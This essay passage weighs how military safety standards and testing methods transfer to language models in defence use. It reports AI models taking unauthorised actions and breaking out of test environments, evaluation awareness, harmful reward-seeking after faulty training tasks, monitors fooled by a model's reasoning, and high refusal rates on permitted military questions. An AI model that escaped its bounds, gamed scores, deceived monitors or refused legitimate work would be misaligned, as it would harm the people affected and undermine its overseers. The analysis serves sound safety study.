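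A contract can still weaken the standard's requirements. If it cites MIL-STD-882E without naming any of the optional tasks, the firm has to follow only the definitions and the general process. One optional task is an analysis of hazards that arise when separate systems work together, which a customer who connects a language model to a command network would probably want.

### Traced code and argued safety

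Airborne software also has a more detailed standard, DO-178C. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart published it in 2011, mainly for civil aircraft, but military programmes often adopt it. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

At the demanding levels, developers break each requirement into smaller ones and link these to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. An auditor can follow the links in both directions. If any code doesn't link back to a requirement, the developers must explain or remove it.

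Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. Suppose a program opens the doors of a drone's weapons bay if the drone is airborne and either the operator has commanded it or an emergency release is active. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make the doors open in one test and stay shut in another. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. The conditions allow eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. Even full coverage would not reveal a missing requirement, for example that the doors must stay shut above a certain speed.

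The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 gives contractors more freedom to choose the evidence they supply for a safety case. For the same drone, the top claim might be that the bay will not open while ground crew are loading weapons. The argument could rest on two independent switches, with circuit tests, software results and maintenance records as evidence. British practice also expects risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under the standard, a firm can use new kinds of evidence without waiting for someone to rewrite a table. But a competent reader has to challenge the argument, and nobody did so effectively for the Nimrod.

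### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

A weapon that works perfectly may still be illegal. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not, though the Pentagon has required its own reviews since the 1970s. Reliability matters to the lawyers mainly where it affects aim. They need the engineers' test results to judge this, but their approval does not replace a safety analysis.

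The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) joins legal review to testing. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and prioritise candidates. Both kinds must follow MIL-STD-882E and leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". It does contain concrete demands on testing:

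- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- They must look for emergent behaviour, which appears when parts interact in ways the designers did not expect.
- For AI systems, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.
- After the initial operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. A new operating state needs tests of its own.
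- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, with a legal review each time. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that protect ships from missile attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive aims for an acceptable rate of unintended engagements rather than the lowest possible rate, which a weapon could reach only by never firing.

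Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. For decision software, a bigger problem may be that the directive covers only weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which chooses targets and commands drones should count as an autonomous weapon, because that software makes the decision to kill. This would bring it under the testing rules. But the proposal covers only software that can both select and engage targets without an operator, so a program that advises an officer would still not be covered.

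President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which favours tighter definitions over new ones because people already confuse the existing terms. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS reports that the order also requires a yearly review. The directive was issued in November 2012 and first revised in January 2023.

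### A language model and a target list

Suppose a language model reads intercepted messages, agents' reports and notes on satellite images, and writes a paragraph about each site planners have proposed for a strike. An officer uses the paragraphs to decide which sites go on the target list. According to one report, a barracks building became a clinic in the spring. The model leaves this out, the officer approves the site, and an aircraft bombs the clinic.

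An engineer applying MIL-STD-882E would first have to decide whether this is a mishap. It is not one on the narrow reading, for the same reason as the strike on the school in Minab. It is one on the wider reading, because nobody intended to kill patients and the standard covers unintentional death. Directive 3000.09 has a fitting term, "unintended engagement", for the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. The wider reading seems better for a system whose main product is information, because the narrow one would exclude the system's worst failure from the analysis.

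On that reading, the severity is catastrophic regardless of how the officer works. The control category depends on whether anything else would catch the omission in time.

| How the officer works | Likely control category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides from the original reports and uses the summary as a reminder | Influential | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
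| Relies on the summary, but other staff check each site against new images and a separate register of protected buildings, with time to remove it | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, plus the design |
| Has only the summary and a minute or two for each site | Semi-autonomous | 1 | The same, plus the code |
| Approves the whole list as a formality, after which software assigns aircraft | Autonomous | 1 | The same, plus the code |

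The model is the same in all four rows, so a supplier cannot give it one safety rating that holds for every customer. A customer can raise the rating overnight by giving the officer less time to check. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites need about 167 hours of work, or seven officers working around the clock for a day. A headquarters with only two officers could not finish in that time and would have moved down the table, even with the same software.

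Applying the categories here takes some judgement because they were written with machinery in mind. The semi-autonomous wording suits an alarm that tells an operator to shut a valve, but it also fits the hurried officer, because a software fault would let the mishap happen and leave no time to respond. Strictly, the "influential" category, which requires less work, concerns "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps, even though the table gives an index for catastrophic ones. That category might be justified if the officer really decides from the original reports, but not merely because the model informs a decision and the product is called "decision support".

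The safeguards also have to be independent of one another. Smith's cautious method would treat the model as always omitting the clinic. If the officer and an image analyst each miss it one time in 20, and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 400. If both start from the same old database entry, one may nearly always miss it when the other does, which brings the rate close to one in 20. In a campaign with ten such buildings, the chance of at least one wrong strike would be about 2.5 per cent if the errors are independent and about 40 per cent if they nearly always coincide.

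The ranking of remedies is useful for this hazard too. Planners could eliminate the hazard by keeping the model's summaries out of target decisions. If they want the summaries, an ordinary program could compare every site's coordinates with the register of protected buildings and block any match. The software could also show the source sentences for each claim and warn the officer when the newest report is old. An instruction to "verify all AI output" is a procedure, the weakest kind of remedy, and it achieves little if the officer has nothing to verify the output against.

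Someone must then accept the remaining risk. If the model's supplier will not disclose enough for the required analysis, the programme has to record a serious risk if the software is at index 2, or a high risk if it is at index 1, and the users' representative must agree to it. That representative speaks for a military command, and nobody in the procedure represents the patients in the clinic, who bear most of the risk.

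If engineers build the summariser into a weapon system, Directive 3000.09 requires them to test it as part of that system, although a semi-autonomous weapon would not need the senior review. If the summariser runs on an office computer and produces only text, the Pentagon could decide that it is not a weapon, and the directive might then add no requirements. Some lawyers would still review it under Article 36 because they consider a tool that shapes the choice of targets to be part of a method of warfare.

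### Four assumptions behind the methods

These methods all start from a stated purpose. Engineers need to know what a system is for before they can list the ways it might fail, and under DO-178C they cannot write a test without a requirement to test against. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Engineers could test a purpose such as "Summarise reports on proposed targets, and never omit evidence that civilians are present", but not one as vague as "Help the intelligence staff".

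They also assume a known operating environment. A safety case applies to a stated setting, and an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. Because conditions in war are hard to predict, engineers usually describe the environment as a range of conditions, such as temperatures, sea states or kinds of jamming. For the summariser, engineers would have to specify the languages, the types of report and the quality of the translations.

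Test results apply only to the version tested, so the configuration has to be fixed. An official accepts a risk for a particular combination of hardware and software, and the government keeps a record of the acceptance for the life of the system. Developers who change a weapon have to work out which evidence still holds and redo the rest. For the summariser, a reworded instruction or a new source of reports could matter as much as new weights and would be easier to overlook.

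Finally, engineers assume that they can trace causes. MIL-STD-882E requires them to identify the "exact software contributors" to a hazard, and the links in DO-178C let them trace a failed test to the responsible code. If the bay doors open on the ground, they can find the faulty condition, correct it and run the four tests again. If the summariser drops the clinic, they may find that the report was cut short before it reached the model, a fault they can repair in the same way. But if the model received the whole report and still left out the clinic, they need to know why before they can tell whether a correction will work on the next report.

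## Whether those methods work on open-ended models

A maintenance summariser on a sealed network can use the same model weights as a public chatbot that takes any question from anyone. Weapons engineers' methods suit the summariser much better. These methods assume a stated purpose, a known environment, a fixed configuration and traceable causes. Whether each assumption holds depends partly on how people use the model, so it can hold for one product and not for another.

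### A purpose that nobody wrote down

The maker of a general-purpose model deliberately leaves its purpose open, so engineers have no list of functions to work through and testers have no requirements to test against. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) design safeguards only for agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a very wide scope.

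An analysis can start from harms instead of functions. A developer doesn't need to foresee every use of a chatbot to require that it never show one patient another patient's records. Such prohibitions work for harms people can describe in advance. They do much less to prevent ordinary wrong answers, which probably cause most of the problems with a public chatbot like T3 AI.

An integrator can also restrict a model to one purpose later. Havelsan could limit MAIN aboard a warship to summarising sensor reports, but the limit has to hold in practice. If the crew can type anything, an officer may ask MAIN which aircraft to shoot at first, and an analysis of summaries would not cover the answer. A screen with a few fixed requests would enforce the limit better than a written instruction that the model might not follow.

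### An environment made of sentences

Engineers who have tested a drone's battery at −20 and +40 degrees can reasonably expect it to work at 10, but language has no scale like temperature. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt brittleness", in which small changes in wording cause large, often unexpected changes in output. A model that interprets "ground runs only" correctly in a mechanic's note may misinterpret "GR only", so success with one phrase is weak evidence about the other.

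Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that it does not fail because a measurable stress gets too high. Language models add a difficulty of their own. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in use.

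Weapons engineers could reply that they already cope with the uncertainty of war by stating a range of conditions. The integrator of a summariser can enforce such a range by accepting only certain forms and languages and sending all other reports to a person. It can also draw its test questions at random from the reports that actually arrive, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. This should work well for maintenance records, which friendly mechanics write, but it works less well for intercepted messages, because the enemy writes some of them.

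### A version that stays put

Strictly, the count of successful tests restarts from zero whenever a model's weights change or its instructions are reworded. Littlewood and Strigini say engineers should be strict about this because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the changed program for a long time without a failure.

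Even so, this is the easiest of the four assumptions to restore. A firm that holds the weights can freeze them together with the instructions, filters and data sources, and repeat its old tests before it releases any change. AI companies already use some of this discipline, which a weapons engineer would recognise, in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month, starting in April 2026, on changes to the simulated tasks on which its models practise and are scored. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of these tasks for problems, and each repaired task needed a new certificate before the company could use it again.

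The discipline has to cover parts that people easily forget. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) looks for hazards in an AI tool that engineers use for hazard analysis. The hazards include an unlogged request to the model, two documents that the tool attributes to different versions of the model without any notice, and governing rules that change between runs. Ordinary version control would deal with all three. However, a frozen model keeps its known weaknesses and gradually goes out of date.

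### A cause that someone can correct

If a summariser omits a clinic from a report, no line of code caused the omission. Anthropic faced this kind of problem in 2026, after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Investigators wanted to know why one model had reasoned as if its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. They examined the training data, studied the model's internal activity and reran it from different points in the record, but found no single root cause.

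The company also withdrew part of an early explanation. In July it had attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation. It later judged that claim too strong because the claim relied on what the models wrote about their own reasoning.

Experiments can still establish causes without tracing every step, much as doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer before they understood how. When Anthropic added clues to one record that the attack was unauthorised, the model involved went ahead much less often. The company also deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty practice tasks where it could score highly by cheating. In simulations, that model became more willing than the ordinary models to take harmful actions for the sake of a score. This is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause such behaviour, though it does not prove that they caused the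 real incidents.

A cause of this kind is less useful to an engineer than a faulty condition in a program, because the repair is usually more training, which changes other behaviour too. In a simulated repeat of one type of incident, the model that worried Anthropic most took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models still did so in roughly 30 per cent. An engineer would have to measure each repaired model again as a new version.

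### What a clean test record proves

Counting failures requires no knowledge of their causes, so testing may look like a way around the problem. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with the same probability *p* every time, and no answer affects the next. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule used earlier for Baykar's tests, with its 95 per cent confidence, comes from finding the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

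*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

After 60 answers without a failure, the tester can be confident that the failure rate is below one in 20, the rate assumed earlier for an analyst who misses a clinic. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million answers without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

Civil aviation's strictest limits allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing through testing alone that a system meets such a limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the best-known argument against trying. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.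 One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

One of the two shortcuts they examined is to plot how the failure rate falls as testers remove faults, then extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the required rate only after 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

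The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs (3*p*², where *p* is the failure rate of each version). But engineers can confirm that independence only by looking for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Programmers who work separately still tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

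Part of this argument does not apply to language models. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing can establish very low failure rates when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. For example, a summariser might handle only a few hundred reports a day in use. If it produces 100 answers a second in testing, three million tests take a little over eight hours.

Marking the answers is much harder. Marking three million answers at five minutes each would take people 250,000 hours, or around 140 working years. A second model could mark them, but if it was trained on much the same text, it may mark the first model's plausible mistakes as correct. Ordinary software can mark some tasks reliably, for example by checking that a summary mentions every protected building named in a report.

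The sample must also resemble real use. Suppose one intercepted message in 1,000 is in a dialect that the model misreads half the time. The model could answer three million test messages perfectly if none were in that dialect, and still fail on one message in 2,000 in real use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

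Modest claims are therefore easier to prove than extreme ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed of proposed surgical robots that even a moderately reliable machine can reduce risk when people do the same job badly. A planner can test in an afternoon whether a summariser catches what tired officers miss, but may be unable to test the claim that it practically never fails and so can replace them.

### When an enemy chooses the questions

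The calculation treats test questions as random draws with a constant chance of failure, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model disclose a secret. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it by trial and error, or by studying a downloaded copy of the weights. The attacker can then reuse that prompt, so the failure rate they experience rises from one in a billion to nearly one.

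The trials also stop being independent, because the attacker learns from each failed attempt and a success makes the next one likely. A phrase that works once may work against every ship and headquarters that runs the same weights, so many copies could fail at once. Adding more random questions to the test would not help.

Testers can measure the attacker's effort instead. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes a skilled person with stated tools needs to break in. A tester could similarly report that ten experts with access to the weights failed to extract a secret in 500 hours. A customer could use that result, but it would lose value as attackers' tools improved, and no formula would convert it into a failure rate.

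### Khlaaf and West on who sets the threshold

A failure rate is useful only if someone has decided what rate is acceptable. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have made that decision themselves. They build on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the first atomic bombs and later formalised risk analysis. Starr held that experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life.

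According to Khlaaf and West, no public body has set such a limit for AI. Companies set their own limits instead and cite an arms race with China to justify haste. They also use engineering terms but change their meanings. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, describes safety targets that developers derive from a safety case. In engineering, the target comes first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it.

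Testing changes in a similar way. Aviation authorities certify a specific design against specific requirements, whereas AI companies test general abilities with puzzles and mixed sets of tasks. Khlaaf and West complain that Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to evaluate such models, also adopted the companies' approach. An official who sees familiar terms may then approve a system that has not had the checks those terms usually refer to. Because military standards often influence civilian ones, Khlaaf and West fear that the lower standard will spread to policing and energy supply.

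Khlaaf and West's point about language is strong, and it matters for any buyer who receives a "safety case" from an AI supplier. The history is more mixed than they suggest. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that military systems often had lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a crew from the enemy also makes accidents more likely. MIL-STD-882E allows an official to accept even a high risk. Defence standards provide a procedure for deciding which risks to accept more than they set a fixed level of safety, and Khlaaf and West's best question is who takes part in that procedure. It is also hard to show that companies' ideas displaced the older methods at the Pentagon, since officials in a hurry might have neglected those methods anyway.

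AI companies can also argue that their tests address a different danger. A hazard analysis of a summariser does not show whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station or would evade its own safeguards. In 2025, Khlaaf and West treated worries about models acting on their own as speculative. The test incidents of 2026 make that view hard to defend, but they do not weaken the case for testing each application.

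Some defenders of AI would accept a model that makes no more mistakes than the analyst it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject this test because models fail in different and less predictable ways. Rejecting it seems too strict where the real alternative is a tired human analyst. But a fault in a shared model can affect every list in a campaign, whereas an analyst's error affects only one, so comparing average error rates leaves out a large part of the risk.

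### Narrow tasks and checks outside the model

Otten and colleagues propose a way to decide how much to check a model confined to one task. They rate an application's autonomy on four levels, from assistance to full automation, and its impact on three. A tool that helps with routine documents needs only normal quality control and a person to check that its output is plausible. A tool that changes a safety-critical design without approval needs extensive validation and a fallback. The scheme closely resembles the control categories in MIL-STD-882E, which suggests that the idea transfers well, but it classifies applications and is not evidence that accidents fall.

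Doshi and colleagues went further and tested the logic of a narrow system. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list and change events and send email, and it might tell colleagues about a private medical appointment when explaining why a meeting has moved. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a rule that separate software can enforce, which forbids any email containing information private to people other than its recipient. Other rules require certain actions, allow safe ones without asking the user, or make the agent ask.

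They then built a mathematical description of the system and had a program search all sequences of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result is stronger than a long run of clean tests because the search covers every sequence within the limit, but it applies only to the description. A real system would also need correct labels on private data, and the researchers had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules. The method also controls only where information goes and doesn't check whether it is true, so it could not detect that a summary had left out a clinic.

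Checks that use another AI model can fail together with the model they monitor. Anthropic replayed its 2026 incidents to see whether its newer monitors would have caught them. The live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A rule that blocks all outside connections would not have this weakness, because it applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

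### Looking for hazards with STPA

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate the kind of accident that worried Perrow, which comes from interactions between parts that each work as intended. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including people and software, and ask how each command could become dangerous. Finally, they look for what might cause this.

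Consider an officer's command to remove a clinic from a target list. STPA asks four questions about it.

- What if the officer never gives the command, because the summary did not mention the clinic?
- What if giving it causes harm, for instance because two sites have similar names and the officer removes the wrong one?
- What if it comes too late, after the software has assigned an aircraft?
- What if it does not last long enough, because an overnight update restores the old list?

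Only the first of these dangers requires the language model to make a mistake. The others would remain even if its summaries were perfect, and a team that tested only the model would miss them.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about an AI agent inside an AI company and found causes that less structured methods may miss. The leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way to find hazards. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

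These results make STPA a good candidate for transfer, particularly as arms makers already use it. They do not show that its lists are complete. Analysts still have to imagine what a controller might do, and a general-purpose model with many tools can do a great deal. STPA also produces no failure rates. A team can use it to work out what to prevent and where to put the checks, but needs other evidence that the checks work.

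### Safety cases from an AI company

Anthropic has made the closest attempt at a safety case for a general-purpose model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review alongside the report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an outside review (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

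By August 2026 the argument had become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A safety engineer would approve of that list but object that many claims end in "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", with no agreed limit to compare them with, and that they cover a huge range of uses instead of one stated use.

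In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". When abilities grow every few months, a safety case that relies on their limits needs an expiry date. Few weapons would need one for that reason.

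Two other METR reviews concern the risk that AI models speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

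METR clearly does more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, since it reads the argument and disagrees in public, but its power is limited. For the October review it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. The November reviewers saw much more, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's published criticism is evidence that its opinions are its own, but it has no power over a model comparable to the US Navy's power to keep an uncertified submarine from diving.

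Giving inspectors more power would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A submarine inspector can check a weld against a set limit, but an inspector of general-purpose models would first have to help develop such a limit.

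### The 2026 test incidents and the rules of a missile range

Defence contractors have long tested weapons that may go off course. On a missile range, planners work out where a missile could stray and keep people out of that area. A safety officer who does not answer to the missile's developers checks conditions before launch and follows the flight. If the missile leaves its corridor, the officer can destroy it over a radio link that does not depend on its guidance system.

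AI companies had looser arrangements in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had reached the internet during security exercises and entered the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth case, and all four exercises came from the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. None of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

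Range rules would very probably have prevented these four incidents. A check before each run would have found the open connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have been enough to prevent them. Someone following the runs could also have stopped them, since each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company discovered the first three incidents only afterwards, by searching roughly 141,000 records. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was not discovered until August.

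Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and its new rules resemble those of a missile range. Testers must verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state what is in and out of bounds, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Unlike missile testers, they should also make sure that the task has a legitimate solution, because a model that cannot find one is more likely to look for one out of bounds.

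Two other cases fit the comparison less well. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, so inspecting the settings might have found nothing wrong. A Claude model took unauthorised actions after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Planners can map how far a missile could travel because its fuel is limited. A model with internet access has no such limit, so testers depend much more on live monitoring and on the means to stop it.

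Even on ranges, the rules sometimes fail. In 1970 an Athena missile launched from Utah towards a range in New Mexico overshot it and crashed in Mexico. Still, an arms maker could teach an AI company something useful about testing, provided that it applies its range discipline to its own language models. A firm that regards a chatbot as office software may never think to do so.

### Which practices survive the move

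The table sorts the practices by how much of each an engineer can keep. It applies to firms that control the whole system. A firm that rents a model from a supplier will keep less.

| Practice | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, complete logs and repeated tests after changes | Carries over whole | Weights, instructions and filters are files that a firm can freeze and compare |
| A named person who accepts the remaining risk | Carries over whole | The duty does not depend on how the system works |
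| Sealed test areas, checks before each run and an independent power to stop | Carries over whole for isolated systems | The risk is escape, as on a missile range; internet access requires more live monitoring |
| Hazard analysis | Needs change | It must start from losses and commands, because the functions have no complete list |
| Safety cases | Need change | They must cover one use and one version, and lapse when abilities grow |
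| Statistical testing | Needs change | It supports modest failure rates if the sample matches real use |
| Backup checks | Need change | The check must use different information from the model it watches |
| Tracing each behaviour to a line of code | Fails | The behaviour comes from billions of learned weights |
| Code coverage | Fails | One prompt exercises nearly all of the program that runs the model |
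| Random tests as proof against attackers | Fails | Attackers search for rare failures and reuse them |
| One approval for every use | Fails | The danger depends on what people do with the answer |

Customers also rely on a firm's record, which appears in no standard. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is therefore one in 12. The calculation applies only if the next project is of the same kind as the earlier ones. A customer could infer something about a firm's eleventh drone from ten safe ones, but very little about its first chatbot.

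## What a military customer means by a safe model

A company that offers a chatbot to the public usually counts it as a failure when the model helps with a harmful request, while an army is more likely to count it as a failure when the model does not carry out a lawful order. A good model can usually meet both standards, since most requests are harmless as well as lawful, but the standards conflict when the lawful order is to hurt someone.

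### Three requests

Suppose a medic asks how long a tourniquet can stay on a soldier's leg when no helicopter will come before dark. Both standards call for an answer. A model may still refuse because its developers trained it to avoid descriptions of severe wounds, or it may tell the medic to go to a hospital. Either response is a training error, and correcting it does civilians no harm. But if the model confidently gives a wrong answer, the soldier could lose the leg, so a customer also needs to test whether the model's answers are right.

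Civilian and military standards of safety conflict when an operations officer asks a model for a plan to destroy a fuel depot with four aircraft. A company that runs a public chatbot cannot tell the officer from someone who wants to attack a depot in their own city, so it has good reason to make the model decline. That reason mostly does not apply on a closed network with vetted users. A developer can resolve the conflict by making a separate version for the armed forces, provided no one else can get access to it.

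Finally, a commander orders the staff to add a television station to the target list. A television station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if, for example, it relays military messages. The only evidence that this station does so is one intercepted call. The obedience standard does not settle this case, because it covers only lawful commands and this one may be unlawful.

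American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly illegal ones. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors as an example of a clearly illegal order. When an order's legality is less clear, service members generally presume it is lawful, though they can ask questions. A model could similarly draft the entry, list the missing evidence and send both to a legal adviser.

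The comparison with a soldier has limits. A soldier who obeys a clearly illegal order can go to prison, but no penalty deters a model, so its behaviour depends on its training and on the software around it. Soldiers also differ, so one may object when the rest stay silent, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistake at every headquarters that uses them.

### How often models turn soldiers away

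FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on requests like the officer's. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, so they have an interest in showing that public models serve soldiers poorly. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions without help from AI. They chose common questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the results do not show how often soldiers would be refused in ordinary use.

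A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission of not having the information. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank reply | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
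| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, a military model made from gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 96.7 |
| EdgeRunner Medium, a military model made from Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.7 | 2.1 | 0 | 33.8 |

The rows for gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B matter most for a defence firm because they show that a firm adapting another company's model can inherit nearly all of its refusals. EdgeRunner fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model for military work, and the result still refused nearly everything that the original refused. EdgeRunner Medium did far better, but that may be due to the Mistral model it came from, for which the researchers did not report results.

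Blank replies probably come from filters around the model, which a supplier can change for a military customer more easily than it can change the model's trained behaviour. FitzGerald and colleagues found that removing refusals from a finished model also made it worse at other tasks, and they would rather train military models without refusals from the start.

A high answer rate is not always good. The researchers also had an AI model write 1,047 questions, many of which contained invented terms or could not be answered. One asked for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming the carrier. A model that asked which ship was meant would serve an officer better than one that answered. DeepSeek R1 answered 67.1 per cent of this set and reported a lack of information in only 1.6 per cent of cases, so it probably made up some of its answers.

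The figures are for public models from 2025. The Pentagon now uses newer versions that suppliers have tuned for government, and those may refuse much less often.

### ARMOR 2025

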